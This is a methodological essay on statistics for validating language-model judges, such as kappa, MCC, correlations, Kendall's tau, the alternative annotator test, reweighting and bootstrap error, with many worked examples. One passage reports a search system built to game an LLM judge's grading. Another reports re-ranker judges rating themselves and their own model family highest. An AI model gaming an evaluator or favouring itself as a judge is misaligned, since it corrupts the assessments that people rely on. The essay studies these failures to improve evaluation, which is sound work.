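A language-model judge often writes "violation" or "no violation" without giving a score, which provides only one point on the ROC curve. A program can still compute an AUC from labels coded as 1 and 0, but the result is just balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.807 for Judge A and 0.746 for Judge B. The two measures are equal because AUC averages over all pairs of a violation and an acceptable response. A pair counts as 1 if the judge flags only the violation, one half if it gives both the same label, and 0 if it flags only the acceptable response. The values for A and B differ even if the judges are the same model at two thresholds, so they do not measure the quality of the underlying scores.

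Average precision computed from labels alone equals recall × precision + (1 − recall) × prevalence. It is 0.264 for judge A and 0.265 for judge B, so it barely distinguishes them.

Kappa, J and MCC need only the labels, but plotting a full curve requires graded scores. Evaluators can get these from the probability that the judge assigns to the word "violation", ask it for a rating on a scale, or run it repeatedly and count how often it flags the response.

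### Correlating a judge's labels with the gold labels

Papers also report item-level correlations between a judge's output and the gold labels. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Kendall's tau-b compares every pair of items and checks whether the judge and the gold labels order them the same way. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) explains that all three equal MCC, also called phi, when there are two labels on each side.

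Pearson's correlation of labels coded 0 and 1 is MCC by definition. Replacing the labels by ranks changes nothing, because two values become two ranks and a correlation ignores such rescaling. For tau-b, a pair of items is in the same order on both sides if one is a true positive and the other a true negative, and in opposite orders if one is a miss and the other a false alarm. All other pairs are tied on at least one side. Judge A has 63 × 784 = 49,392 pairs in the same order and 20 × 133 = 2,660 in opposite orders. Tau-b divides the difference by the geometric mean of two counts, the pairs with different gold labels and the pairs with different labels from the judge:

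tau-b = (49,392 − 2,660) / √(83 × 917 × 196 × 804) = 0.427

For yes-or-no labels, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all equal MCC, so a paper that lists all four has reported one result four times. Adding a third label between yes and no, such as "cannot assess", generally makes Spearman's and Pearson's correlations differ.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting only one of these coefficients and adding kappa, which is never further from zero than MCC and equals it only if the judge flags as many items as the gold labels do. They use the gap between kappa and MCC as a sign of how far the judge's flag rate is from the gold rate. The gap is 0.048 for Judge A and 0.007 for Judge B, which is consistent with A's heavier over-flagging. But comparing 196 flags with 83 violations is more direct and also shows that the judge flags too much. The gap can't show the direction of the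 error, because kappa falls below MCC whether a judge flags too much or too little.

They also surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and evaluators. They classified 11 as mainly about graded scores, seven about comparisons of two responses, three about yes-or-no criteria, two about panels of judges, and one about a mixture of label types. The papers rarely presented their handling of ties, refusals and invalid outputs as a deliberate choice. The survey gives less support to the warning about redundant coefficients, because the papers reporting several correlations do so for graded scores, where the coefficients can differ.

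#### A judge that is one grade too generous

On graded scores, a judge can correlate perfectly with the gold labels without ever matching them. Suppose the gold labels are people's grades for 100 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 answers at each grade from 1 to 4. Judge E always gives one grade more than the gold label. Judge F gives a 2 to ten answers that people graded 1, and a 1 to ten that people graded 2. It makes the same swap between grades 3 and 4, so it uses each grade as often as people do.

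| | Exact matches | Pearson and Spearman | Kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge E | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Judge F | 60 of 100 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Subtracting one from each of Judge E's grades would make them all correct. No such adjustment helps Judge F, because it has mixed up answers of different quality. Correlation is the better guide if someone will recalibrate the judge or use only its ranking of the answers. If a grade of 3 means a pass, E's labels are unusable as they stand, since it passes every answer that deserves a 2. Quadratic weighted kappa is a compromise between assessing the ranking and assessing the grades themselves, because it penalises a shift in the average grade but gives partial credit for near misses.

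Some evaluations use both kinds of measure. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first removes judges whose scores correlate too weakly with the human consensus and then tests the rest with kappa. A judge counts as human-like only if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816.

Comparing an agreement coefficient with a rank correlation can also help explain why judges disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judge models score 200 outputs on each of several measures. Krippendorff's alpha was nearly the same as the average Spearman correlation, even where agreement was poor. If the judges had differed only in how generous they were, the correlation would have been high and alpha low, so they must also have disagreed about which outputs were better.

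Kappa can be compared with a rank correlation only if both describe the same scores. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how models clarify scientific tasks, checked two judges against people on 80 cases. Kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 on the two main yes-or-no measures. Spearman's correlation was at least 0.90 on two continuous measures, which the paper calls even stronger agreement. The higher number doesn't establish that, because the two coefficients measure different things. The average error of at most 0.06 on the continuous measures is better evidence of agreement, because a correlation would also be high for a judge that was consistently too generous.

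### Ranking systems by a judge's labels

In a typical test of search engines, several systems answer the same queries and assessors grade the passages they return. Each system then gets a score that is higher the closer it puts relevant passages to the top. If a language model replaces the assessors, its labels may differ from theirs without changing which system wins. Researchers therefore compare the two orders of systems, usually with Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

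tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A tau of 0.90 means that the two orders differ on 5% of the pairs, and a tau of 0.50 means that they differ on 25%.

The LLMJudge challenge shows how far tau and kappa can diverge. Eight teams, including the organisers, produced 42 sets of labels for 4,423 pairs of a query and a passage from TREC's 2023 data, with four grades from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared them with the human labels. Tau ranged only from 0.83 to 0.95, while kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. Five of the label sets show how little one says about the other:

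| Judge | Average grade (people: 0.90) | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard grading prompt | 0.72 | 0.286 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on TREC labels from 2019–2021 | 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 8B, grading four criteria first | 1.46 | 0.183 | 0.948 |
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 1.19 | 0.075 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on TREC labels from 2019–2022 and the challenge's development set | 0.56 | 0.259 | 0.835 |

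The first judge in the table has the highest kappa of all 42, and the second has the highest tau. Of the two judges with the best tau in the table, one is much too strict and the other much too generous. Another Llama judge never used the top grade, which people gave to 377 passages, but still reached a tau of 0.944.

Merging the grades into relevant and not relevant raises the highest kappa to 0.43. Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *LLMJudge*, using an earlier release with 39 label sets from seven groups. Arabzadeh and Clarke give a ceiling of 0.45 on four grades for the seven groups, well above the 0.29 in the full results.

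Some of the low agreement may come from the human labels. One participant found it hard to get a kappa above 0.3 on the development data and suspected that the dataset was harder or noisier than others. Another team found GPT-4o's labels closer to what it expected than the official ones, so it trained a judge on them instead. This judge had a kappa of 0.206 and a tau of 0.909, almost the same as the 0.211 and 0.904 for the same method trained on the official labels.

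As a benchmark, Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a comparison of two sets of human labels on an earlier TREC task, in which tau was 0.896 and kappa was 0.52. They suggest a minimum tau of 0.9 for replacing people. Of the 42 label sets, 28 meet this minimum, including the one from the GPT-3.5 judge with a kappa of 0.075, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that individual labels are usable.

#### Why wrong labels can give the right order

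A judge with the same error rates for every system shrinks the gaps between systems by the factor J, as it does with violation rates, but keeps their order as long as J is positive. A judge that is one grade too generous adds one grade to every system's average, also without changing their order. Random errors partly cancel over many passages. Systems also often return the same passages, so a single wrong grade can move several scores in the same direction.

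Labels with a low kappa can still rank systems well, but this needs many labels per system. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) ranked systems in two ways with the same labels. Mean average precision (MAP) uses the first 100 results for each query, while mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on where the first relevant result appears among the top ten. For seven judges on five years of TREC data, tau was lower with MRR than with MAP in 34 of the 35 comparisons. One small model's labels for 2023 had a kappa of 0.269 and gave a tau of 0.79 with MAP and 0.48 with MRR.

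The judges in this study were mostly re-rankers, models that normally reorder the results of a first search. A re-ranker gives each passage a relevance score. To turn it into a judge, the researchers either used the "true" or "false" that some models generate or applied a threshold to the score. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA, a judge based on GPT-4o, in roughly 40–50% of comparisons. On the 2023 data, the two measures preferred different judges:

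| Judge | Kappa | Tau (MAP) |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 0.418 | 0.849 |
| Rank1-14B, a re-ranker that reasons before answering | 0.394 | 0.909 |

The threshold mattered a lot for some re-rankers. For RankLLaMA-13B, the threshold that gave the best tau for MRR was about 5 on the 2022 data and about 0 on the 2023 data. Rank1 was much less sensitive because most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few labels.

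A method that orders individual passages better can still order systems worse. Arabzadeh and Clarke asked GPT-4o to choose the more relevant of two passages, and found that this matched the human order better than any other method they tried. It agreed on 91% of comparisons between the best passages and unacceptable ones, and on 71% of those between the best and acceptable ones. Yes-or-no labels left 77% of the best-versus-acceptable comparisons tied. Yet they gave a higher tau for systems on the 2020 and 2021 data (0.922 and 0.904, against 0.852 and 0.816 for the pairwise choices). Ranking the systems apparently did not require separating the best passages from acceptable ones.

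#### Where the order fails

A high tau can come from easy comparisons. In a 2024 TREC test, UMBRELA's ranking of 75 systems agreed with the human ranking at a tau of 0.89, and other researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examined this result. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84. The number of reversed pairs barely changed, from roughly 150 to 140, so only about 1% of the pairs that involved a weak system were reversed. Those pairs had raised tau because they were easy to order.

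Among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite orders in the two rankings. The system ranked first by UMBRELA was fifth in the human ranking, and the one people ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's. Disagreement about the top systems matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

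The tau of 0.51 for the top 20 systems shows that the 0.89 for all 75 is weak evidence of how well UMBRELA ranks the best ones. Part of the drop would occur with any judge, since the best systems are close together and people had labelled only 27 queries. Clarke and Dietz do not report how well a second group of people would have reproduced the top 20, so the 0.51 does not prove that UMBRELA is worse than another human panel.

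One system's misplacement is harder to attribute to chance. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. Clarke's team had built it to exploit automatic grading by ordering its results with a language model's relevance judgments. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz then reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's own labels. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. Kappa between UMBRELA's labels and the human labels did not change, because the labels were the same. Tau depends on which systems are compared, so a judge that ranked last year's systems well may misrank systems designed to exploit it.

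Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found similar problems with GPT-4's labels on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. When they scored systems by average precision, tau ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. A version of tau that weights the top of the ranking more heavily ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, and some systems moved more than 40 places. Of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, 36–72% did under GPT-4's labels, even with equal numbers of queries. However, GPT-4 and the people had labelled different queries, so some of these conflicts would have occurred even if GPT-4 had made no mistakes.

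Averaging cannot remove errors that favour particular systems. When Meng and colleagues used re-rankers to judge re-rankers, each judge tended to give the highest scores to itself and others from the same family. RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and RankLLaMA-13B did the reverse. A single kappa over all passages would not reveal this preference, but comparing the judge's error rates on each system's results could.

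## What a reported kappa value can tell a reader

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most take these words from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who split the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch called their own guidelines arbitrary. Later authors changed the words or the boundaries. *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* uses a version by the medical statistician Douglas Altman, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter one that Mary McHugh proposed in 2012.

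| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.20 | slight | poor | none |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | good | moderate |
| 0.81–0.90 | almost perfect | very good | strong |
| Above 0.90 | almost perfect | very good | almost perfect |

A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "moderate" to McHugh, and too low even for tentative conclusions by Klaus Krippendorff's standard. Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, asked content analysts for at least 0.80 and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

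With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.61 means about 80% agreement. In the running example, it would mean 94% agreement for a judge that flagged the right number of responses. According to *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, McHugh objects to the older bands because 61% agreement is not "substantial" in a clinical laboratory, where an error rate of 40% would be serious. This objection relies on reading a kappa of 0.61 as 61% agreement. A laboratory may well need a higher standard, but that depends on the errors, which kappa does not count directly.

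No single scale can work for every task, because kappa depends on prevalence and on the number of labels. The kappa of the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity is "substantial" on an evenly split set and "slight" when 1% of responses are violations. At 85% accuracy, a judge's kappa is "substantial" with two equally common labels and "almost perfect" with ten. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme case. Eight raters applied each checklist item to 20 extracts from medical records. Agreement was between 90% and 100% on every item, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.006 to 1.000, so McHugh's labels ran from "no agreement" to "almost perfect". A single dissenting rating among the 160 for an item produces a kappa of −0.006.

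### Human agreement as a yardstick

It is more informative to compare a classifier's kappa with the kappa that people reach on the same items. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied whether people work differently with a chatbot after reading an inflated or a modest description of it. A language model classified each message to the chatbot as directive (a bare command) or collaborative (building on the chatbot's last answer). Three people labelled 100 of the messages, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.506. The classifier's kappa was 0.269 against their majority label and between 0.25 and 0.30 against each person. The classifier was clearly worse than a person at this task, which readers could not tell if its kappa were only described as "fair".

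Comparing the classifier's kappa against the majority label with the kappa between individual people makes the classifier look better than it should. If each rater knows the right label for some share of the items and labels the rest at random, in the gold proportions, a rater's kappa against the truth equals that share, and the kappa between two raters is the product of their shares. People who reach 0.506 with one another would then have a kappa of about 0.71 against the truth. If the two labels were equally common, a fourth person of the same ability would reach about 0.63 against the majority of the other three, so the classifier's 0.269 should be compared with roughly 0.63. Another like-for-like comparison is between the classifier's kappa with individual people, 0.25 to 0.30, and the 0.506 between people.

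On one task, people who had read a modest description sent more collaborative messages than people who had read an inflated one. Morabito and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors cannot have created this difference, because the classifier had no information about which description a participant had read. Errors at equal rates in all groups would only shrink the difference. But people who had read an inflated description also sent shorter messages on that task, so the error rates would differ if the classifier was less accurate on short messages.

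The human-likeness test in *Judge's Verdict* turns this comparison into a score. Three people and 54 judges graded the same 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. Each judge's score is the distance of its average kappa with the three people from the human mean of 0.801:

z = (judge's mean kappa − human mean kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Twenty-three judges passed as human-like. Another four were more than one standard deviation above the mean, which the benchmark calls "super-consistent".

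The kappas are easier to interpret than the z-scores. The standard deviation used for the z-scores comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of people, so it poorly estimates how much human pairs vary. If the three pairs happen to agree about equally well, a judge can fail with a kappa only slightly below the human mean. The published z-scores also do not fit the formula. Qwen2.5-72B has a kappa of 0.785, below the human mean, but a z-score of +0.14. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same kappa, 0.728 and 0.730, but z-scores of −1.55 and −2.73. This may be because the paper describes a version in which the human figures change with the judge added to the group. The paper's text also gives the human-like judges kappas between 0.781 and 0.816, but its table includes some as low as 0.753.

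A "super-consistent" judge is not necessarily suspect. The four judges in this category have kappas with people between 0.804 and 0.813, slightly above the mean of 0.801 between people. *Judge's Verdict* leaves open whether they are more reliable than a person or ignore nuances over which people disagree. Under the simple model of knowing and guessing, a judge that always gave the true label would have a kappa of about 0.89 with each person (the square root of 0.801), so any judge that makes fewer errors than a typical annotator should exceed the human mean.

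*When Less Is More*, the study of workplace queries, reports a kappa of 0.815 for the model against the majority label and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.872 among the three people. It describes both as "almost perfect", which hides a difference between them. Relative to the disagreement expected by chance, the model disagreed with the majority about 45% more than the people disagreed with one another (0.185 against 0.128). Whether that matters depends on how the labels are used.

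### The alternative annotator test

Comparing kappa with a verbal scale or a human average does not establish whether a model judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) make this point about kappa, F1 and correlations in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They add that kappa was designed to measure agreement within a group, not to compare a model with the group's members. Their test checks whether the model represents the other annotators about as well as a given person does.

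At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test then leaves out one person at a time:

1. For each item, count how many of the remaining people the model matches, and how many the left-out person matches.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and the share on which that person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
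3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin, which reflects the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat for every person, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it wins against at least half of them.

Researchers choose the margin. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), for example, used 0.15 for three graduate students, the value Calderon and colleagues recommend for skilled annotators. With that margin, a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than every person. Suppose that on 100 items the left-out person is closer to the others on 15, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the person's share is 0.90 and the model's is 0.85. The difference of 0.05 is two standard errors below the margin, so the model wins. If the other two comparisons have the same result,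 the model still wins all three after the correction.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal activity of language models, compared a model with human annotators who agreed poorly with one another. Their mean kappa on 58 items was 0.29, which the paper calls "moderate" although it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The model passed, reaching 0.44 and winning all three comparisons. This is good evidence that the model was no worse than these annotators, but weak evidence that anyone's labels were right. On a second task, the paper describes a model that passed as "statistically indistinguishable" from people. That is too strong, because passing only shows that the model is not worse than people by more than the margin.

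The basic form of the test can also accept a constant classifier. Suppose three people agree perfectly on 100 responses, eight of which are violations. A judge that never flags anything ties with the left-out person on 92 responses and loses on eight. The difference of 0.08 is significantly below the margin of 0.15, so by the test's criterion the judge beats all three people, even though its kappa is 0. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, which is needed when violations are rare.

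*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version by some of the same researchers, uses a chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the agreement of a human panel with that of the same panel after the model's label has replaced one human label per item. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement, which is one minus the human panel's alpha. If the human panel's alpha is 0.80, it may fall by 0.02, and if it is 0.30, it may fall by 0.07. In the example with eight violations, the judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail.

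This version of the test does not require the same people to label every item. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because when panel members barely agree, there is no shared signal for the model to preserve.

### How the choice of items changes kappa

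When one label is rare, researchers often choose validation items by the judge's own labels, with equal numbers of each. This guarantees enough flagged items to check, but it also changes the marginals and therefore kappa. Suppose someone had checked only 100 of the responses that Judge A flagged and 100 that it did not. On average, the results would be:

| | All 1,000 responses | 100 flagged, 100 not flagged |
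|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.648 |
| Precision | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.928 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.590 |
| Kappa | 0.379 | 0.297 |

Precision is unaffected because it is calculated only from flagged responses, which the sample represents fairly. Recall looks much higher than it is because the sample contains half of the flagged responses but only an eighth of the unflagged responses, which include the missed violations.

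To undo the distortion, one restores each judge label to its share of the full data before computing anything else:

reweighted cell = share of the judge's label in the full data × (cell count / sampled items with that label)

About 32 of the 100 flagged responses in the sample are violations, and Judge A flags 19.6% of all responses. The reweighted share of true positives is therefore 0.196 × 0.321 = 0.063, as in the full matrix. Reweighting the other three cells the same way recovers the kappa of 0.379. If the sample is balanced by gold label instead, the weights must come from the gold frequencies, and recall and specificity need no correction.

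Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) published enough to try this on real data. They had GPT-4o-mini decide whether chatbots completed users' tasks in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The two researchers then labelled 300 conversations themselves, 100 for each of the model's labels (completed, partially completed and not completed). They also estimated how often they would agree with the model on WildChat as a whole. Their two estimates imply that the model labelled roughly 83% of conversations completed, 5% partially completed and 12% not completed. With those weights, the published matrices give:

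| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, balanced sample | 52% | 39% |
| Agreement, reweighted | 72% | 81% |
| Kappa, balanced sample | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Kappa, reweighted | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Agreement if the model always answered "completed" | 70% | 92% |

Reweighting changes which annotator the model agrees with more on raw agreement, but not on kappa. The model's 81% agreement with the second annotator is below the 92% it would have reached by always answering "completed". That annotator labelled nearly everything completed, including many conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only wrote "Hi". The first annotator usually labelled those conversations not completed, and the kappa between the two annotators was only 0.25. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the model's label mostly tracked whether the user had a concrete task, and they interpret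 their completion results cautiously.

Balancing a sample across classes does not always distort kappa. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often language models make unsupported claims about a user. A judge sorted the claims into four classes, and one person checked 100 claims from each, giving a kappa of 0.863. Kappa is still 0.863 after reweighting the sample to the average class shares in the paper's leaderboard, because no class is very rare and the judge is fairly accurate on all of them.

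The same matrix shows a bias that kappa does not. The judge put 41.6% of claims in the two unsupported classes, compared with about 45.5% in the reweighted human labels, because it accepted some claims that the person considered unsupported and seldom made the opposite error. The main result reported by Sun and colleagues may therefore be about four percentage points too low, even though they describe the kappa as "almost perfect".

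Balanced sampling also makes the estimate of overall agreement less precise. In the WildChat study, the estimate of 72% has a standard error of about four points because it depends mainly on 78 conversations, which represent 83% of the data. A random sample needs no reweighting, but it may contain too few examples of a rare category. *When Less Is More* drew 1,000 queries at random, and only about 3% of all queries belonged to its middle category. The sample should therefore contain around 30 of them, too few to estimate precisely how well the model recognises that category.

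### Sampling error

Any kappa from a sample would have been somewhat different with other items. A simple approximation to its standard error is

standard error ≈ √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items] / (1 − expected agreement)

The approximate standard error of kappa is 0.046 for Judge A and 0.054 for Judge B, both larger than the 0.037 difference between their kappas. Approximate 95% intervals run from 0.29 to 0.47 for A and from 0.31 to 0.52 for B. On Landis and Koch's scale, A is "fair" and B is "moderate", but each interval includes values from both bands. These standard errors treat expected agreement as fixed. A fuller formula that lets the marginals vary gives slightly smaller ones, 0.038 and 0.047.

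*Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) argues that such uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers, and that researchers would often do better to collect more data than to debate which metric is best. It also warns that a large test set can still contain very few items of a rare class. In the running example, the 83 violations are 8% of the responses, but they account for about two-thirds of the sampling variance in Judge A's kappa and three-quarters of that in Judge B's. Recall has a standard error of about 0.05 for each judge, and specificity only about 0.01. Adding only acceptable responses would do little to improve the estimate of recall.

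Comparing two separate intervals is not the best way to compare two judges, because both labelled the same responses. If a sample happens to contain many difficult violations, both kappas fall, and their difference changes less. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 1,000 responses at random from the 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each response's gold label and both judges' labels together.
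2. Compute both kappas and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

If the items came from a sample balanced by label, each resample should keep the original number of items per label and apply the weights before computing kappa. If several responses answer the same prompt, it is safer to resample whole prompts, since errors on those responses may be related.

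Two separate confusion matrices are not enough for a paired bootstrap, because they don't show which responses both judges got wrong. If Judge B flags only responses that Judge A also flags, the 0.037 difference in kappa has a standard error of about 0.034. If their errors are unrelated within each class, the standard error is about 0.054. Neither case gives good evidence that B's kappa is really higher. For a difference this small to be significant at the 5% level, the evaluators would need roughly 3,300 responses in the first case, including about 270 violations, and 8,500 in the second, including about 700.

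Validation sets for language-model judges are often small. Morabito and colleagues used 100 messages, so their overall kappa of 0.269 has a standard error of about 0.10. Each of their three tasks had only 32 to 34 messages. The classifier's kappas on these tasks were 0.199, 0.395 and 0.217, each with a standard error of about 0.17, so the differences between tasks could easily be chance. Neither the standard-error formula nor the bootstrap accounts for errors in the gold labels, unless the procedure also draws different annotators, as Omar and colleagues' does.

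### What readers need to recompute a score

A reader cannot calculate accuracy, recall or how serious the errors are from kappa alone. The full confusion matrix lets a reader work out all of these, as well as kappas for merged labels. It should contain counts, because a reader cannot estimate the sampling error from percentages without the number of items.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the items and, if they balanced the sample, each label's share of the full data. Readers can work out the label shares in Hicke and Tomlinson's data only because the paper includes two reweighted agreement figures along with the matrices. They still cannot reweight the kappa between the two annotators, because the table comparing them does not show how the model labelled the conversations on which the annotators disagreed.

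A report should also explain how the study handled ties and invalid outputs, and which items people skipped. *When Less Is More* states that a senior annotator settled ties in the majority vote and that items with a missing label did not count. In the WildChat study, each annotator could skip conversations that were not in English, which left 258 conversations for one and 273 for the other, so the two kappas cover slightly different sets. A file with one row per item avoids most of these problems if it lists every person's label, the judge's raw output, the label derived from that output, and the item's sampling weight. The file can omit private texts.
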